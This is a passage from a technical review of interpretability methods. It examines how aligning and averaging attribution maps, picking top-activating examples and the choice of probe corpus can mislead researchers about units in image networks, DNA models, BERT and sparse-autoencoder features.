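| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
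| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

In the first layer, units use almost the whole theoretical receptive field. At pool5 they use a square 72 pixels wide out of a possible 195, or about 14% of the area. The sizes are similar in the two networks, which were trained on different tasks with different photographs, so they probably depend more on the architecture than on what the units detect.

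The averaged map is a fairly good guide to the approximate extent of a unit's field. But it also includes any variation in where the important pixels are. If the maps have no negative values and equal totals, and width means standard deviation, then along each axis

(width of the average)² = mean of (width of each map)² + (spread of the maps' centres)²

Suppose each map is 15 pixels wide by this measure, and the centres still vary by 20 pixels after alignment. The average is then √(225 + 400) = 25 pixels wide, which is wider than the area the unit uses on any single image. Some variation is unavoidable at pool5, because the unit has only 6 by 6 positions per image, about 32 pixels apart. Centring on one of these positions can be off by about 16 pixels in each direction, which also blurs the outline of whatever the unit responds to.

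When examples are lined up by firing location and averaged, parts that move relative to that location largely disappear. Suppose a unit needs both a wheel and a headlamp, each with an attribution of 10. The wheel is always at the firing location, but the headlamp appears equally often at each of ten places around it. The average has a 10 in the middle and a 1 at each of the ten places. This makes the unit look like a wheel detector with faint context, although each example's map has two equally strong spots. A cutoff at half the maximum would remove the headlamp from both the picture and the measured size.

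Averaging merges alternatives that never occur together into one pattern. If half the images have an attribution of 10 to the left of the centre and the other half have 10 to the right, the average is 5 on each side. A unit that uses both sides at half strength on every image would produce the same average.

Re-centring also assumes that a unit's position in the grid of activations corresponds to the pixels beneath it. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) tested this by altering an image in small steps to push the activation at one position towards zero, then checking which pixels had changed. In a deep classifier with a 7 by 7 grid, some positions depended on a small area, such as a bear's ear, and others on much of the bear and its background. In deep face-recognition networks, positions at the top of the grid depended on the centre of the face. The paper illustrates this with one photograph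 of a bear and one face, so it is unclear how common such displacements are.

Aligning maps on the spot where the unit fires most can separate decisive pixels that were already in the same place. Suppose the decisive pixels are in the middle of two 224-pixel images, but the unit fires most in the top row of the grid on the first image and in the bottom row on the second. Re-centring moves the decisive pixels 96 pixels down in the first map and 96 pixels up in the second. The average then has two weak spots and nothing in the middle.

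The occluding patch can distort the maps too. Zhang and Günther note that black squares and noise add sharp edges to an image, which might resemble features of some class. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) instead uses a soft-edged patch that fades the image towards its local average brightness.

Occlusion is also slow. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (Cichy, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) reused the method with K = 25. At 5,000 copies per image, that takes about 125,000 runs for each unit. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a faster method, which enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and keeps the pixels above a threshold. This needs only one run per image, but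 it relies entirely on the assumption that Zhang and Günther dispute.

### How alignment creates a peak from noise

If a map consists of 100 independent values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of many such maps is close to 0 everywhere. Lining the maps up first means shifting each one, with wraparound at the edges, so that its largest value is in the middle. The largest of 100 such values is 2.51 on average, so the average map now has a peak of about 2.5 in the middle. Shifting doesn't change the sum of a map, which is 0 on average, so the other 99 positions must add up to −2.51, or about −0.025 each.

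Even a small number of maps produces a convincing peak. With 25 maps, chance moves the average by about 0.2 at an ordinary position and by about 0.09 at the centre. The false peak is about twelve times as high as the background noise, so it would be highly significant in a test that ignored the alignment. The peak is higher with larger maps because they contain more values to choose from, and it reaches about 3.85 with 10,000 values per map.

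In a real map, neighbouring values are usually similar, so the single high value becomes a smooth blob. For example, when an 11-pixel patch moves by 3 pixels, it still covers mostly the same pixels. If each pixel contributed only independent noise, aligning each map on its maximum would give a rounded peak roughly 11 pixels wide at half its height. The peak's width would come from the patch, even though it would look like a small, well-defined receptive field.

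Zhou and colleagues centred each map on the unit's firing location, which is a weaker form of this bias. The firing location comes from the activations on the original image, so the researcher doesn't search the discrepancy map for its highest value. Suppose the alignment depends on the maximum of some other score, and r is the correlation between that score and the map's noise at the same position. For maps of 100 normal values, the expected height of the false peak is

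r · 2.51

It is 2.51 if the score is the map itself, 0.5 if r is 0.2, and 0 if the score and the map are unrelated. The random content of the patches cannot affect where the unit fired on the original image, so the noise it adds averages out.

A unit that has learned nothing can still show a central peak. If the researcher measures the activation at the firing location, a patch outside the unit's theoretical receptive field has no effect. At pool5, this field is 195 pixels wide, so all the attribution must lie within roughly 100 pixels of the centre in each direction. Selecting the strongest examples adds another bias, because most disturbances will lower an unusually high activation.

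### Einstein from noise

Electron microscopists call this effect "Einstein from noise". In cryo-electron microscopy, researchers image many frozen copies of a molecule. The images are extremely noisy, so the researchers align them and take the average. One way to align them is to compare each image with a template, a guess at what the molecule looks like. If the images contain only noise and the template is a photograph of Einstein, the average looks like Einstein.

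Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, analysed why. Let x be the template, n₁, ..., n_M the noise images, and T_ℓ the operation that shifts an image by ℓ positions. For each image, the researcher finds the shift of the template that matches best, then undoes that shift and averages:

R_i = the ℓ that maximises ⟨n_i, T_ℓ x⟩

x̂ = (1/M) · Σ T₋R_i n_i

The angle brackets mean multiplying two images value by value and adding up the products. If the template is a single bright pixel, the best shift puts that pixel on the image's largest value. In the aligned-noise example, the researcher is therefore using a dot as the template and gets a dot back.

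For other templates, Balanov and colleagues describe the result by treating an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which sets where its crests fall). The phases largely determine where edges and contours appear. If the noise is independent and Gaussian, the phases of the average, x̂, converge to those of the template, and their mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/M. The magnitudes need not match, so the average may be a recognisable but distorted Einstein.

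For a template with a large number of values d, and with its strength spread over enough waves, the magnitudes match too, up to a common factor of σ√(2 ln d). Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and √(2 ln d) is the rate at which the largest of d normal values grows. The mean squared error of the phase of wave k is approximately

1 / (4 · M · ln d · |X_k|²)

where X_k is the template's component at that wave and the whole template has length 1. With 10,000 values and equally strong waves, 5,000 noise images give a typical phase error of about 13 degrees, and 500,000 images reduce it to 1.3 degrees. Collecting more data, which normally helps against noise, makes the false picture sharper. Other kinds of noise don't always produce the template's phases, but Balanov and colleagues prove that the average remains positively correlated with the template.

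This problem was central to a dispute over a 2013 paper that reported the structure of an HIV molecule. Four follow-up papers in the same journal debated whether the images contained the molecule or just noise. Balanov and colleagues advise against relying on the aligned average alone when images are this noisy, and recommend cross-validation and independent reconstructions. They also suggest using smooth templates, because fine detail in a template can reappear in the average.

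Attribution maps carry the same risk if a researcher shifts each one to fit an expected picture, such as a face with two eyes and a mouth. The average will somewhat resemble a face even if the unit does not respond to faces.

### Motifs from DNA networks

Genomics researchers have used alignment on a large scale. Many proteins that switch genes on and off attach to DNA at short patterns of letters known as motifs. Researchers train convolutional networks to predict where these proteins attach. The networks' first-layer units, called filters, slide along the DNA and score each short window of letters.

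To see what a filter has learned, researchers collect the windows that activate it strongly, line them up, and count how often each letter occurs at each position. The cutoff for strong activation varies. *DeepCpG* keeps every window that activates the filter at more than half of its maximum, while *Massive experimental quantification allows interpretable deep learning of protein aggregation*, which applies the idea to proteins, uses at most the ten strongest. *DeepGeSeq*, a recent software library, still turns filters into motifs and compares them with databases of known ones.

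In this procedure the filter itself acts as the template. A filter with random weights fires most on windows that happen to fit those weights, so aligning these windows reproduces the weights as a motif. *QTFPred* measures this effect using information content, which is 0 bits at a position where all four letters are equally common and 2 bits where the letter is always the same. For JUND, one of the proteins studied, trained filters gave motifs with 5.68 bits and randomly initialised filters gave motifs with 3.58, nearly two thirds as much. The random motif correctly describes which letters the filter responds to, but it isn't something the network learned about DNA.

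A match with a database is also weak evidence. In *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, Koo and Eddy (2019) planted 12 known motifs in random DNA and trained networks to detect them. Because they knew which motifs mattered, they could check whether the filters' motifs were correct. Each network had 30 first-layer filters, and they trained each design five times.

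One network kept the highest activation in each stretch of two positions. About 36 of its 150 filters (24%) matched some motif in the database, but only about one (0.7%) matched a planted motif. Another network kept only the highest activation in each stretch of 25 positions, and 98% of its filters matched a planted motif. The two networks were about equally accurate, scoring 0.966 and 0.973 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

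Koo and Eddy attribute the difference to where the network assembles a motif. If the first layer preserves positions well, one filter can learn CAC and another GTG, and a later layer can combine them into CACGTG. If the first layer blurs positions, its filters have to learn whole motifs. An aligned motif can therefore describe a filter well and still be only a fragment of the pattern the network uses.

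### Clustering before alignment

In *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) avoid the problem of fragments by starting from the network's output. For every letter, they compute an attribution that combines the effects of all the filters. Then they look for stretches of DNA with unusually high or low total attribution, which they call seqlets, and cluster these before averaging.

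To compare two seqlets, the method slides one along the other, also tries the sequence of the opposite DNA strand, and keeps the best similarity. The choice of similarity measure affects the result. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of attributions

(−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1)

The ordinary correlation of (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1) with (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0) is 0.98, although the two lists agree at only one position. Its correlation with (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1) is only 0.87, although they agree at six. The one large value therefore determines which list correlates better. The paper's measure adds up the smaller absolute value at each position, counted as negative where the signs differ, and divides by the sum of the larger absolute values. It gives 4/11 for the first comparison and 7/11 for the second, so the list with more matching positions scores higher.

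After clustering, the method builds one motif per cluster. It begins with the seqlet with the largest total attribution, aligns the next one to it, averages them, and continues with the rest. As a check, it tries splitting each sufficiently large cluster in two, and keeps the split if the averages of the two parts have a correlation below 0.8.

Clustering largely solves the problem of alternatives that never occur together. For the map that has 10 on the left in half the images and 10 on the right in the other half, a single average gives 5 on both sides, but two clusters would give two correct averages. (If the two patterns differ only by a shift, however, sliding merges them again.) Clustering can also help with a moving part, provided that each arrangement is common enough to form a cluster. By default, the method breaks up clusters with fewer than 30 seqlets and assigns each seqlet to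 a larger cluster if it is similar enough, so a rare motif can end up in the average of a common one.

Choosing the best of many alignments also makes unrelated seqlets look more alike than they are. Two seqlets of 40 letters that must overlap by at least 70% can be aligned in 25 ways, or 50 counting both strands. If the similarities at these alignments were independent and normally distributed, the best of the 50 would be about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean by chance. Clustering then groups the seqlets that look most alike, and each group's average becomes the template for its next member. In *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025), Balanov and colleagues extend their analysis of "Einstein from noise" to similar procedures that align repeatedly, using each round's result to guide the next.

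Shrikumar and colleagues guard against noise by comparing the totals with those from shuffled DNA, or with a fitted noise distribution if the user supplies no shuffled sequences. But if fewer than 3% of windows pass the resulting threshold, the default settings lower it until 3% do. So even attributions that are pure noise will supply some windows, which only the later filters can remove. The method also doesn't test whether the attributions themselves are reliable, which Koo and Eddy describe as an open problem.

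### Averaged gradient maps

Studies of the "effective receptive field" don't have to choose a shift. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) compute how much the activation at the central output position changes with each input pixel, then pool these gradient maps over many inputs. Because they always use the central position, the maps are already aligned whatever the images contain, so no search for a maximum can create a peak.

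The result still has a peak, which comes from the architecture. Pixels near the centre can influence the output along more routes than pixels at the edge. With three layers that each look at three neighbouring positions in a row, the number of routes from the seven input positions is

1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

With more layers, this pattern approaches a Gaussian. For n layers with windows of width k and equal weights, its standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12). Twenty layers with windows of width 3 give a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels, although the theoretical receptive field is 41 pixels wide.

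Luo and colleagues also analysed networks with random weights. The average gradient over many such networks is zero at every pixel because positive and negative values cancel, but the variance of the gradient has the same bell shape as before. An untrained network would therefore produce a round, central field, so such a field is no evidence that a unit has learned to focus on anything. Training can change the field's size. In a network for labelling street scenes, the diameter grew from 100 to almost 150 pixels, out of a theoretical 505.

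Later studies use the same name for different statistics. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) sets negative gradients to zero on each image before averaging, so that they cannot cancel positive ones. *VisionHOPE* (2026) also keeps only positive gradients and averages over 50,000 images. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) takes absolute values. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) averages squared gradients, which gives the variance plus the square of the mean.

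Two studies that make these choices differently could report fields of different sizes for the same network. If the absolute gradients fall off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 pixels, their squares fall off with a standard deviation of 60/√2, or about 42 pixels.

Averaging can also reveal a real pattern that is hard to see in single examples. Kim and colleagues found that the gradient map of one image is sparse and depends on the image, while the average over many images contained a fine checkerboard, with some pixels having much more influence than their immediate neighbours. They traced this to layers that move an odd-sized window in steps of two, so that some pixels fall into more windows than others. When they changed the windows to even sizes and retrained the networks briefly, the checkerboard disappeared. This is strong evidence that the pattern came from the network,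 because they changed the network and not the averaging.

### Controls for alignment

The simplest control is to run the same procedure on shuffled data. If a researcher has centred each map on its own maximum, they can shuffle the values within each map, then align and average as before. Shuffling doesn't change a map's largest value, so the middle of the average will be exactly as high as it was. The height of the peak therefore doesn't depend on how the attributions were arranged, and only the values around it can. For maps centred on the firing location, the researcher can instead centre each map on the firing location from another image. Any structure that remains cannot depend on where the unit fired in the map's own image.

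Shuffled data should keep the properties that are not being tested. Shrikumar and colleagues mention shuffling DNA so that pairs of neighbouring letters stay as frequent as before, because completely random DNA would be too easy to tell from real DNA. Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013) replaced only the fine detail in electron microscopy images with noise (*High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*). If fine detail still appears in the final structure, the processing created it.

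An untrained network shows what the architecture and the pooling produce together. In *QTFPred*, the gap between 3.58 and 5.68 bits is more informative than either figure alone. Cichy and colleagues used several such controls when comparing networks with human brain activity, including an untrained network, one trained with random labels and one trained on noise images. The untrained network predicted activity in the primary visual cortex better than the trained one did. They didn't apply these controls to their receptive fields, but doing so could show which properties of a field require training on real images.

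To check whether the result depends on how the shifts were chosen, a researcher can align the examples again with a second rule. The two rules should use different information, such as the firing location and a hand-drawn outline of the object. The researcher could also split the measurements. Because the patches in Zhou and colleagues' procedure have random content, the occlusion can be run twice with different patches, and the shifts found from one set of maps can be applied to the other set before averaging it. If the noise in the two sets is independent, the false peak of 2.5 falls to 0, while a real peak remains, though a little blurred if the shifts are imprecise.

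Mapping the variance alongside the mean helps detect parts that change position between images and cases where the unit uses one part or another. In the example with the wheel and the headlamp, each of the ten places has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9, because its attribution is 10 on a tenth of the images and 0 on the rest. Weak context that contributed 1 on every image would have the same mean but a variance of 0. For the unit that uses either the left or the right, the variance is 25 on each side, compared with 0 for the unit that always uses both at half strength.

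A false peak created by alignment can also have low variance. When maps of 100 random values are each centred on their own maximum, the variance across maps is about 0.18 in the middle and 0.95 elsewhere, because the maxima are all fairly close to 2.5.

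## How well do the strongest examples represent a unit?

Zhou and colleagues kept only the K images on which a unit fired most before they aligned or averaged any maps. With K = 25, that is one in 8,000 of their 200,000 images. Top-k selection is convenient because the strongest examples usually have something obvious in common. But a summary of them describes the whole unit only if the weaker examples look similar or matter too little to need describing.

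### Neuron 221 on three corpora

A unit's strongest examples can change completely depending on which dataset is searched, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They used BERT, a language model, to turn each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. They then ranked the sentences in a dataset by how strongly each one activated neuron 221, and read the ones at the top.

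| Corpus | Sentences | Strongest sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears |
| Wikipedia passages | 58,645 | Events from history and the news, each starting with a date |
| Novels | 198,085 | Characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |

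A researcher who used only one of these corpora could have called neuron 221 a detector of song titles, dates, or people pulling things out of bags, depending on the corpus. Each description fails on the other two corpora.

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a random sample of Wikipedia as a fourth corpus and showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron. Others were the top ten for a random direction, ranked by a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers. The rest were ten sentences picked at random. For each set, two annotators noted any property that at least three sentences shared. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not how the researchers had chosen them.

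| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Random sets of sentences rarely had a pattern, so the patterns in the top sentences were mostly real. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, while a neuron with a single meaning that showed up in its top sentences would have had only one pattern.

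### Three causes of the illusion

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the changing patterns to three causes. The first is that the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's 768-dimensional space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus with high accuracy. Ranking sentences by the same neuron therefore selects from a different region for each corpus.

The second cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of a corpus in any direction tend to be neighbours. Neighbouring towns also tend to be similar. The ten French towns furthest to the north-east are in Alsace, and share a style of building and many German-sounding names. The ten Spanish towns furthest to the north-east are in Catalonia, and also have a lot in common. It would be a mistake to conclude that "north-east" means Alsatian or Catalan.

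To test this explanation, the researchers compared how far a neuron's top sentences are from each other with how far they are from their nearest neighbours in the full space. If the top sentences are neighbours, the two sets of distances should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference is statistically significant, but both overlaps are small, which makes this fairly weak support for the paper's conclusion that the patterns come primarily from neighbourhoods.

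The third cause is variation between annotators. One found 40 patterns in 25 sets and another found 23 patterns in 40 sets, so the patterns people see in a list of examples depend partly on the annotator.

On the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences that lie furthest from the rest fill 48% of the 7,680 places in the top tens of all 768 neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appears in the top ten of 56 neurons, so it reveals little about any one of them. However, the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% of sentences, and even 10%, so outliers are not its main cause.

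BERT's neurons do carry some information that holds across corpora. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation and, for every neuron and each of 915 common tokens, checked whether the token's frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. In a single corpus, 23% to 30% of the neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend, but only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora. By chance, 1.7% of pairs would show a trend in one corpus, and only about one in 13 million would in four independent corpora. The consistent trends are therefore real, but they mostly concern words like "can", "is" and "was", and someone reading ten sentences would hardly notice that "was" is slightly more frequent than usual.

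### Why random directions matter

In the BERT experiment, the top ten examples showed a pattern as often for random directions as for neurons. The procedure normally produces a coherent top ten for almost any direction, so getting one does not show that the network uses that direction. The comparison is not very precise, because with 25 and 33 sets the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points either way.

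It also applies to a particular kind of unit, the 768 numbers in BERT's residual stream, which is the running total that every layer reads and adds to. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues note in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that individual coordinates of a residual stream are not expected to be especially meaningful. By contrast, a network applies a nonlinear function separately to each neuron inside a layer, which may be why such neurons did better than random directions in *Feature Visualization*.

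SAE features need a stricter control than random directions, because SAE training favours directions that are rarely active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained SAEs on activations from Pythia language models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers tested whether it could use those explanations to recognise which tokens made a feature fire.

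In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The gap was larger in the smallest models than in the largest. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random code every time it occurred. *SAEBench* (2025) also reports only slightly higher scores for SAEs on a trained Pythia-1B than for SAEs on a randomly initialised one.

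A random network can produce tidy features because its activations still carry information about the input token. An SAE can then learn a feature that fires on one token, and its top examples will be perfectly consistent. Bricken and colleagues saw this when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer language model. They found that many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and could not make much sense of the others.

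The top examples do contain information that separates trained networks from random ones, but it is in how a feature's activation is spread over different tokens rather than in how coherent the examples are. Heap and colleagues measured this spread using entropy, which is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models the entropy rises from layer to layer, as features respond to ideas that many words can express. In random models it tends to be lower and doesn't rise in this way.

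### Probe datasets for current models

Researchers still have to choose a probe dataset when they explain SAE features. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, which summarises an image classifier using a million ImageNet photographs, lists dependence on the choice of dataset as a limitation. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) also notes that SAE features in image models are usually explained from the top k images, which assumes that the researcher has a set of images to choose from.

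Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much the choice of corpus matters for about 250 SAE features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They explained and scored the features separately on four corpora: the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub. They then calculated what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A share of 1 would mean that each feature keeps the same score on every corpus, and a share of 0 would mean that no differences between features are stable across corpora.

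The share was 0.15 in Pythia and 0.41 in Apertus for the most stable of the four scores, which tests whether an explanation helps a model recognise activating texts. Some of this variation is legitimate, because a feature for programming terms should behave differently on GitHub and in Wikipedia. But even when the researchers only drew different examples from the same corpus, the share was just 0.18 and 0.07. The average over all features hid the problem. In Pythia, it stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora while individual features' scores rose and fell.

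Unlike the three unrelated descriptions of neuron 221, these explanations remained similar by automatic measures of meaning, but their scores changed. The samples were also small, at 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens per corpus, or 320,000 tokens. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million. A rare feature fires only a few times in 320,000 tokens, so larger samples would probably make the scores more stable.

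A corpus also limits how strong the "strongest" examples can be. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses a model that receives a direction and writes texts intended to activate it. The study tested 512 features from an SAE with 131,000. For 31% of them, the best of eight generated texts activated the feature more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens. For 11%, none of the eight activated the feature at all, so generated texts can't completely replace corpus examples. A stronger text may also have the same subject as the corpus examples, in which case the corpus was enough to name the feature.

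### The share of a neuron's effect in its top images

Even with a perfect probe dataset, the strongest examples might account for little of what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the network's answers changed on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. (Most of these neurons are channels, so the researchers ranked images by the channel's average activation.)

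The impact of neuron k on image x is

I_k(x) = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2

Here ΔAcc is the accuracy on that image with the neuron minus the accuracy without it, as a fraction of all the images that the network classifies correctly. ΔL is the corresponding difference in loss, as a fraction of the total loss. A positive impact means that the neuron helps. Top Impact is then the share of the total that falls on the most strongly activating fraction β of images:

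TI_k(β) = Σ |I_k(x)| over the top β of images / Σ |I_k(x)| over all images

If every image mattered equally, Top Impact would equal β.

| Top images (β) | Number of images | First layer | Last block of layers | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 15 | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| 0.2% | 100 | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
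| 50% | 25,000 | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

The first two rows correspond to methods that people use. MILAN, which trains a network to describe neurons, uses a neuron's top 15 images, and one version of CLIP-Dissect, another labelling method, uses the top 100. On average, the top 15 images account for 0.258% of the neuron's effect, and the top 100 account for 1.522%.

The 15 strongest images make up 0.03% of all images and carry 0.258% of the effect, so their average effect per image is nearly nine times the overall average. Their combined share is still tiny because there are so few of them. The strongest images are more representative in later layers, where the top 10% carry 39% of the effect, than in the first layer, where they carry 12%.

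Ignoring the images that activate a unit more weakly is a problem when they show something different from the strongest ones, as they do for neuron 136 in the last block. Oikarinen and Weng divided this neuron's activations into eight equal ranges between zero and the maximum, and counted which kinds of image fell into each. The images show snow and skiing at high activations, and dog-like animals at lower ones. Labelling methods that use only the top images miss the dogs. The two roles may have a common origin, since ImageNet includes huskies and dogsleds, but "snow" would still predict poorly when the neuron fires.

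Neuron 140 is a milder case. It responds to birds throughout its activation range, but to different types at different levels. A label based only on its top images would therefore be too narrow, though in the right category.

Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts fitted to all its activations. The sum for neuron 136 starts with 2.78 · snowmobile + 2.60 · ski + 1.97 · sled. In this block of ResNet-50, the activations predicted by the best version of their method had an average correlation of 0.38 with the actual activations on new images, compared with 0.19 for the best of three earlier labelling methods. So weaker activations contain a pattern that a description can capture, although much of the variation remains unexplained.

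The small shares in the table depend partly on how Top Impact is calculated. It adds up absolute values, so small changes in opposite directions increase the total instead of cancelling. The accuracy term is nonzero only when removing the neuron changes whether the network's answer is correct. This probably happens most on images the network was already unsure about, however strongly the neuron fires.

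The strongest image's share of a unit's effect also depends on whether the unit's output is replaced by zero or by its average. Suppose a channel outputs 1 on 99 images and 10 on one image, and its effect is proportional to the change in its output. Replacing the output by zero changes it by 10 on the strongest image and by 99 in total on the others, so the strongest image has about 9% of the effect. Replacing it by its average, 1.09, changes it by 8.91 on the strongest image and by 0.09 on each of the others, so the strongest image has half of the effect. Using zero includes the effect of removing the constant level of 1, which the rest of the network may rely on, while using the average mostly leaves that level in place.

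### The case for strong activations

The best argument for focusing on strong activations comes from Bricken and colleagues, who studied SAE features in a one-layer language model. A feature with activation f adds f times a fixed direction to the layer's output. That output has a nearly linear effect on the logits, the scores from which the model calculates the probability of each next token. Doubling the activation therefore roughly doubles the feature's effect on the logits, so errors in explaining weak activations involve only small effects.

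Their main example is a feature that fires on Arabic script. Because computers store Arabic letters in well-defined blocks of character codes, the researchers could automatically score every token for how likely it was to be Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That second share is 25% among the weakest activations and 98% among activations above 5.

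Three quarters of the weakest firings are therefore on something other than Arabic. But Arabic is still about 190 times as common among the weakest firings as in the data as a whole. These firings show a weaker form of the same preference, which was not true of the dogs for neuron 136.

An ordinary histogram counts every firing equally, so many weak firings can make a feature look unselective. Bricken and colleagues also use an "expected value plot", which multiplies the number of firings at each activation level by that level. Suppose a feature fires 200 times at strength 0.5, with 50 of these on Arabic, and 800 times at strength 6, with 784 on Arabic. Arabic accounts for 834 of the 1,000 firings, or 83%, but 4,729 of the 4,900 units of total activation, or about 97%. In their actual plot, too, most of the activation comes from Arabic script.

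The weighted figure measures the feature's effect only if that effect is proportional to activation. Proportionality is a good approximation for the logits of a one-layer model. It is less accurate for probabilities, which barely change once the model is nearly certain. For larger models, Bricken and colleagues say the claim rests on conjectures and heuristic arguments.

Templeton and colleagues nevertheless make the same claim about Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. For each of four features, they had another model rate how well about 1,000 activating texts matched the feature's description. Texts with strong activations all matched well, and the match became looser as activations weakened. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, seems to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. In their experience, setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without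 making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. This suggests that weak activations carry little information, though a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the model behaves the same.

### Why the two findings are compatible

The results for ResNet-50 and for the Arabic feature concern different kinds of units. Many channels in an image classifier respond at least somewhat to a large share of images, so thousands of moderate effects can outweigh a few large ones. *Curve detectors*, a study of an image network, describes a more selective neuron that fires in 11% of cases. SAE features are far sparser. If a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, the top 0.2% include every token it fires on, so its Top Impact at that point is 100%.

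The studies also measure different effects. Oikarinen and Weng add up changes in accuracy and loss over a whole dataset and calculate the top images' share. Bricken and colleagues compare the effect of one strong activation with that of one weak activation. In ResNet-50, a top image can have nine times the average effect even though the top 15 together account for 0.25% of the total.

The argument for studying strong activations does not justify relying on the top 20 examples. A feature that fires on 0.1% of 40 million tokens fires 40,000 times, so the top 20 are 0.05% of its firings. Even if each is three times as strong as the average, together they account for only 0.15% of the total activation, though the share can be much larger if the activations are heavy-tailed. The claim about Arabic script covers all activations above 5, not just the strongest.

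Bricken and colleagues warn against judging units by the top examples alone, because many polysemantic neurons then appear to have one meaning. When they compared features with neurons, they divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and took examples from all of them. One of the researchers scored the examples without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. For the features, the explanations fitted examples from the stronger intervals better than those from the weaker ones.

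The top examples can also fail to show something that a whole layer represents. Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples of every neuron in their model for Arabic script and found only one example containing it. The neuron whose activations were most similar to those of the Arabic feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. A researcher who read every top-20 list would have seen almost no sign that the layer distinguishes Arabic.

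A list of firings also can't show where a unit fails to fire. The Arabic feature often doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", where a second feature fires instead. The description "fires on Arabic script" fits the feature's top examples perfectly but overstates how much of Arabic script it fires on.

Finally, the rule that stronger means clearer applies within a feature, not between features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, calculated each feature's share of the total SAE activation on an input. Across hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features each, the ten features that fire most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation. The features with the largest average shares were systematically harder to interpret than the rest. An average that weights every feature equally can therefore make an SAE look clearer than the features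 that contribute most to its activation.

### Ranking examples by relevance

If researchers care about strong activations because of their effects, they can rank the examples by effect directly. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, do this for image classifiers. They extend layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the credit-passing method that Binder and colleagues analysed. If neuron j has credit R_j and neuron i supplied z_ij of its total input z_j, then i receives

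R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

For example, if two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a credit of 8, they receive 6 and 2 of that credit. Concept Relevance Propagation follows only the credit that passes through a chosen channel. This produces a map of the pixels that mattered to the output through that channel.

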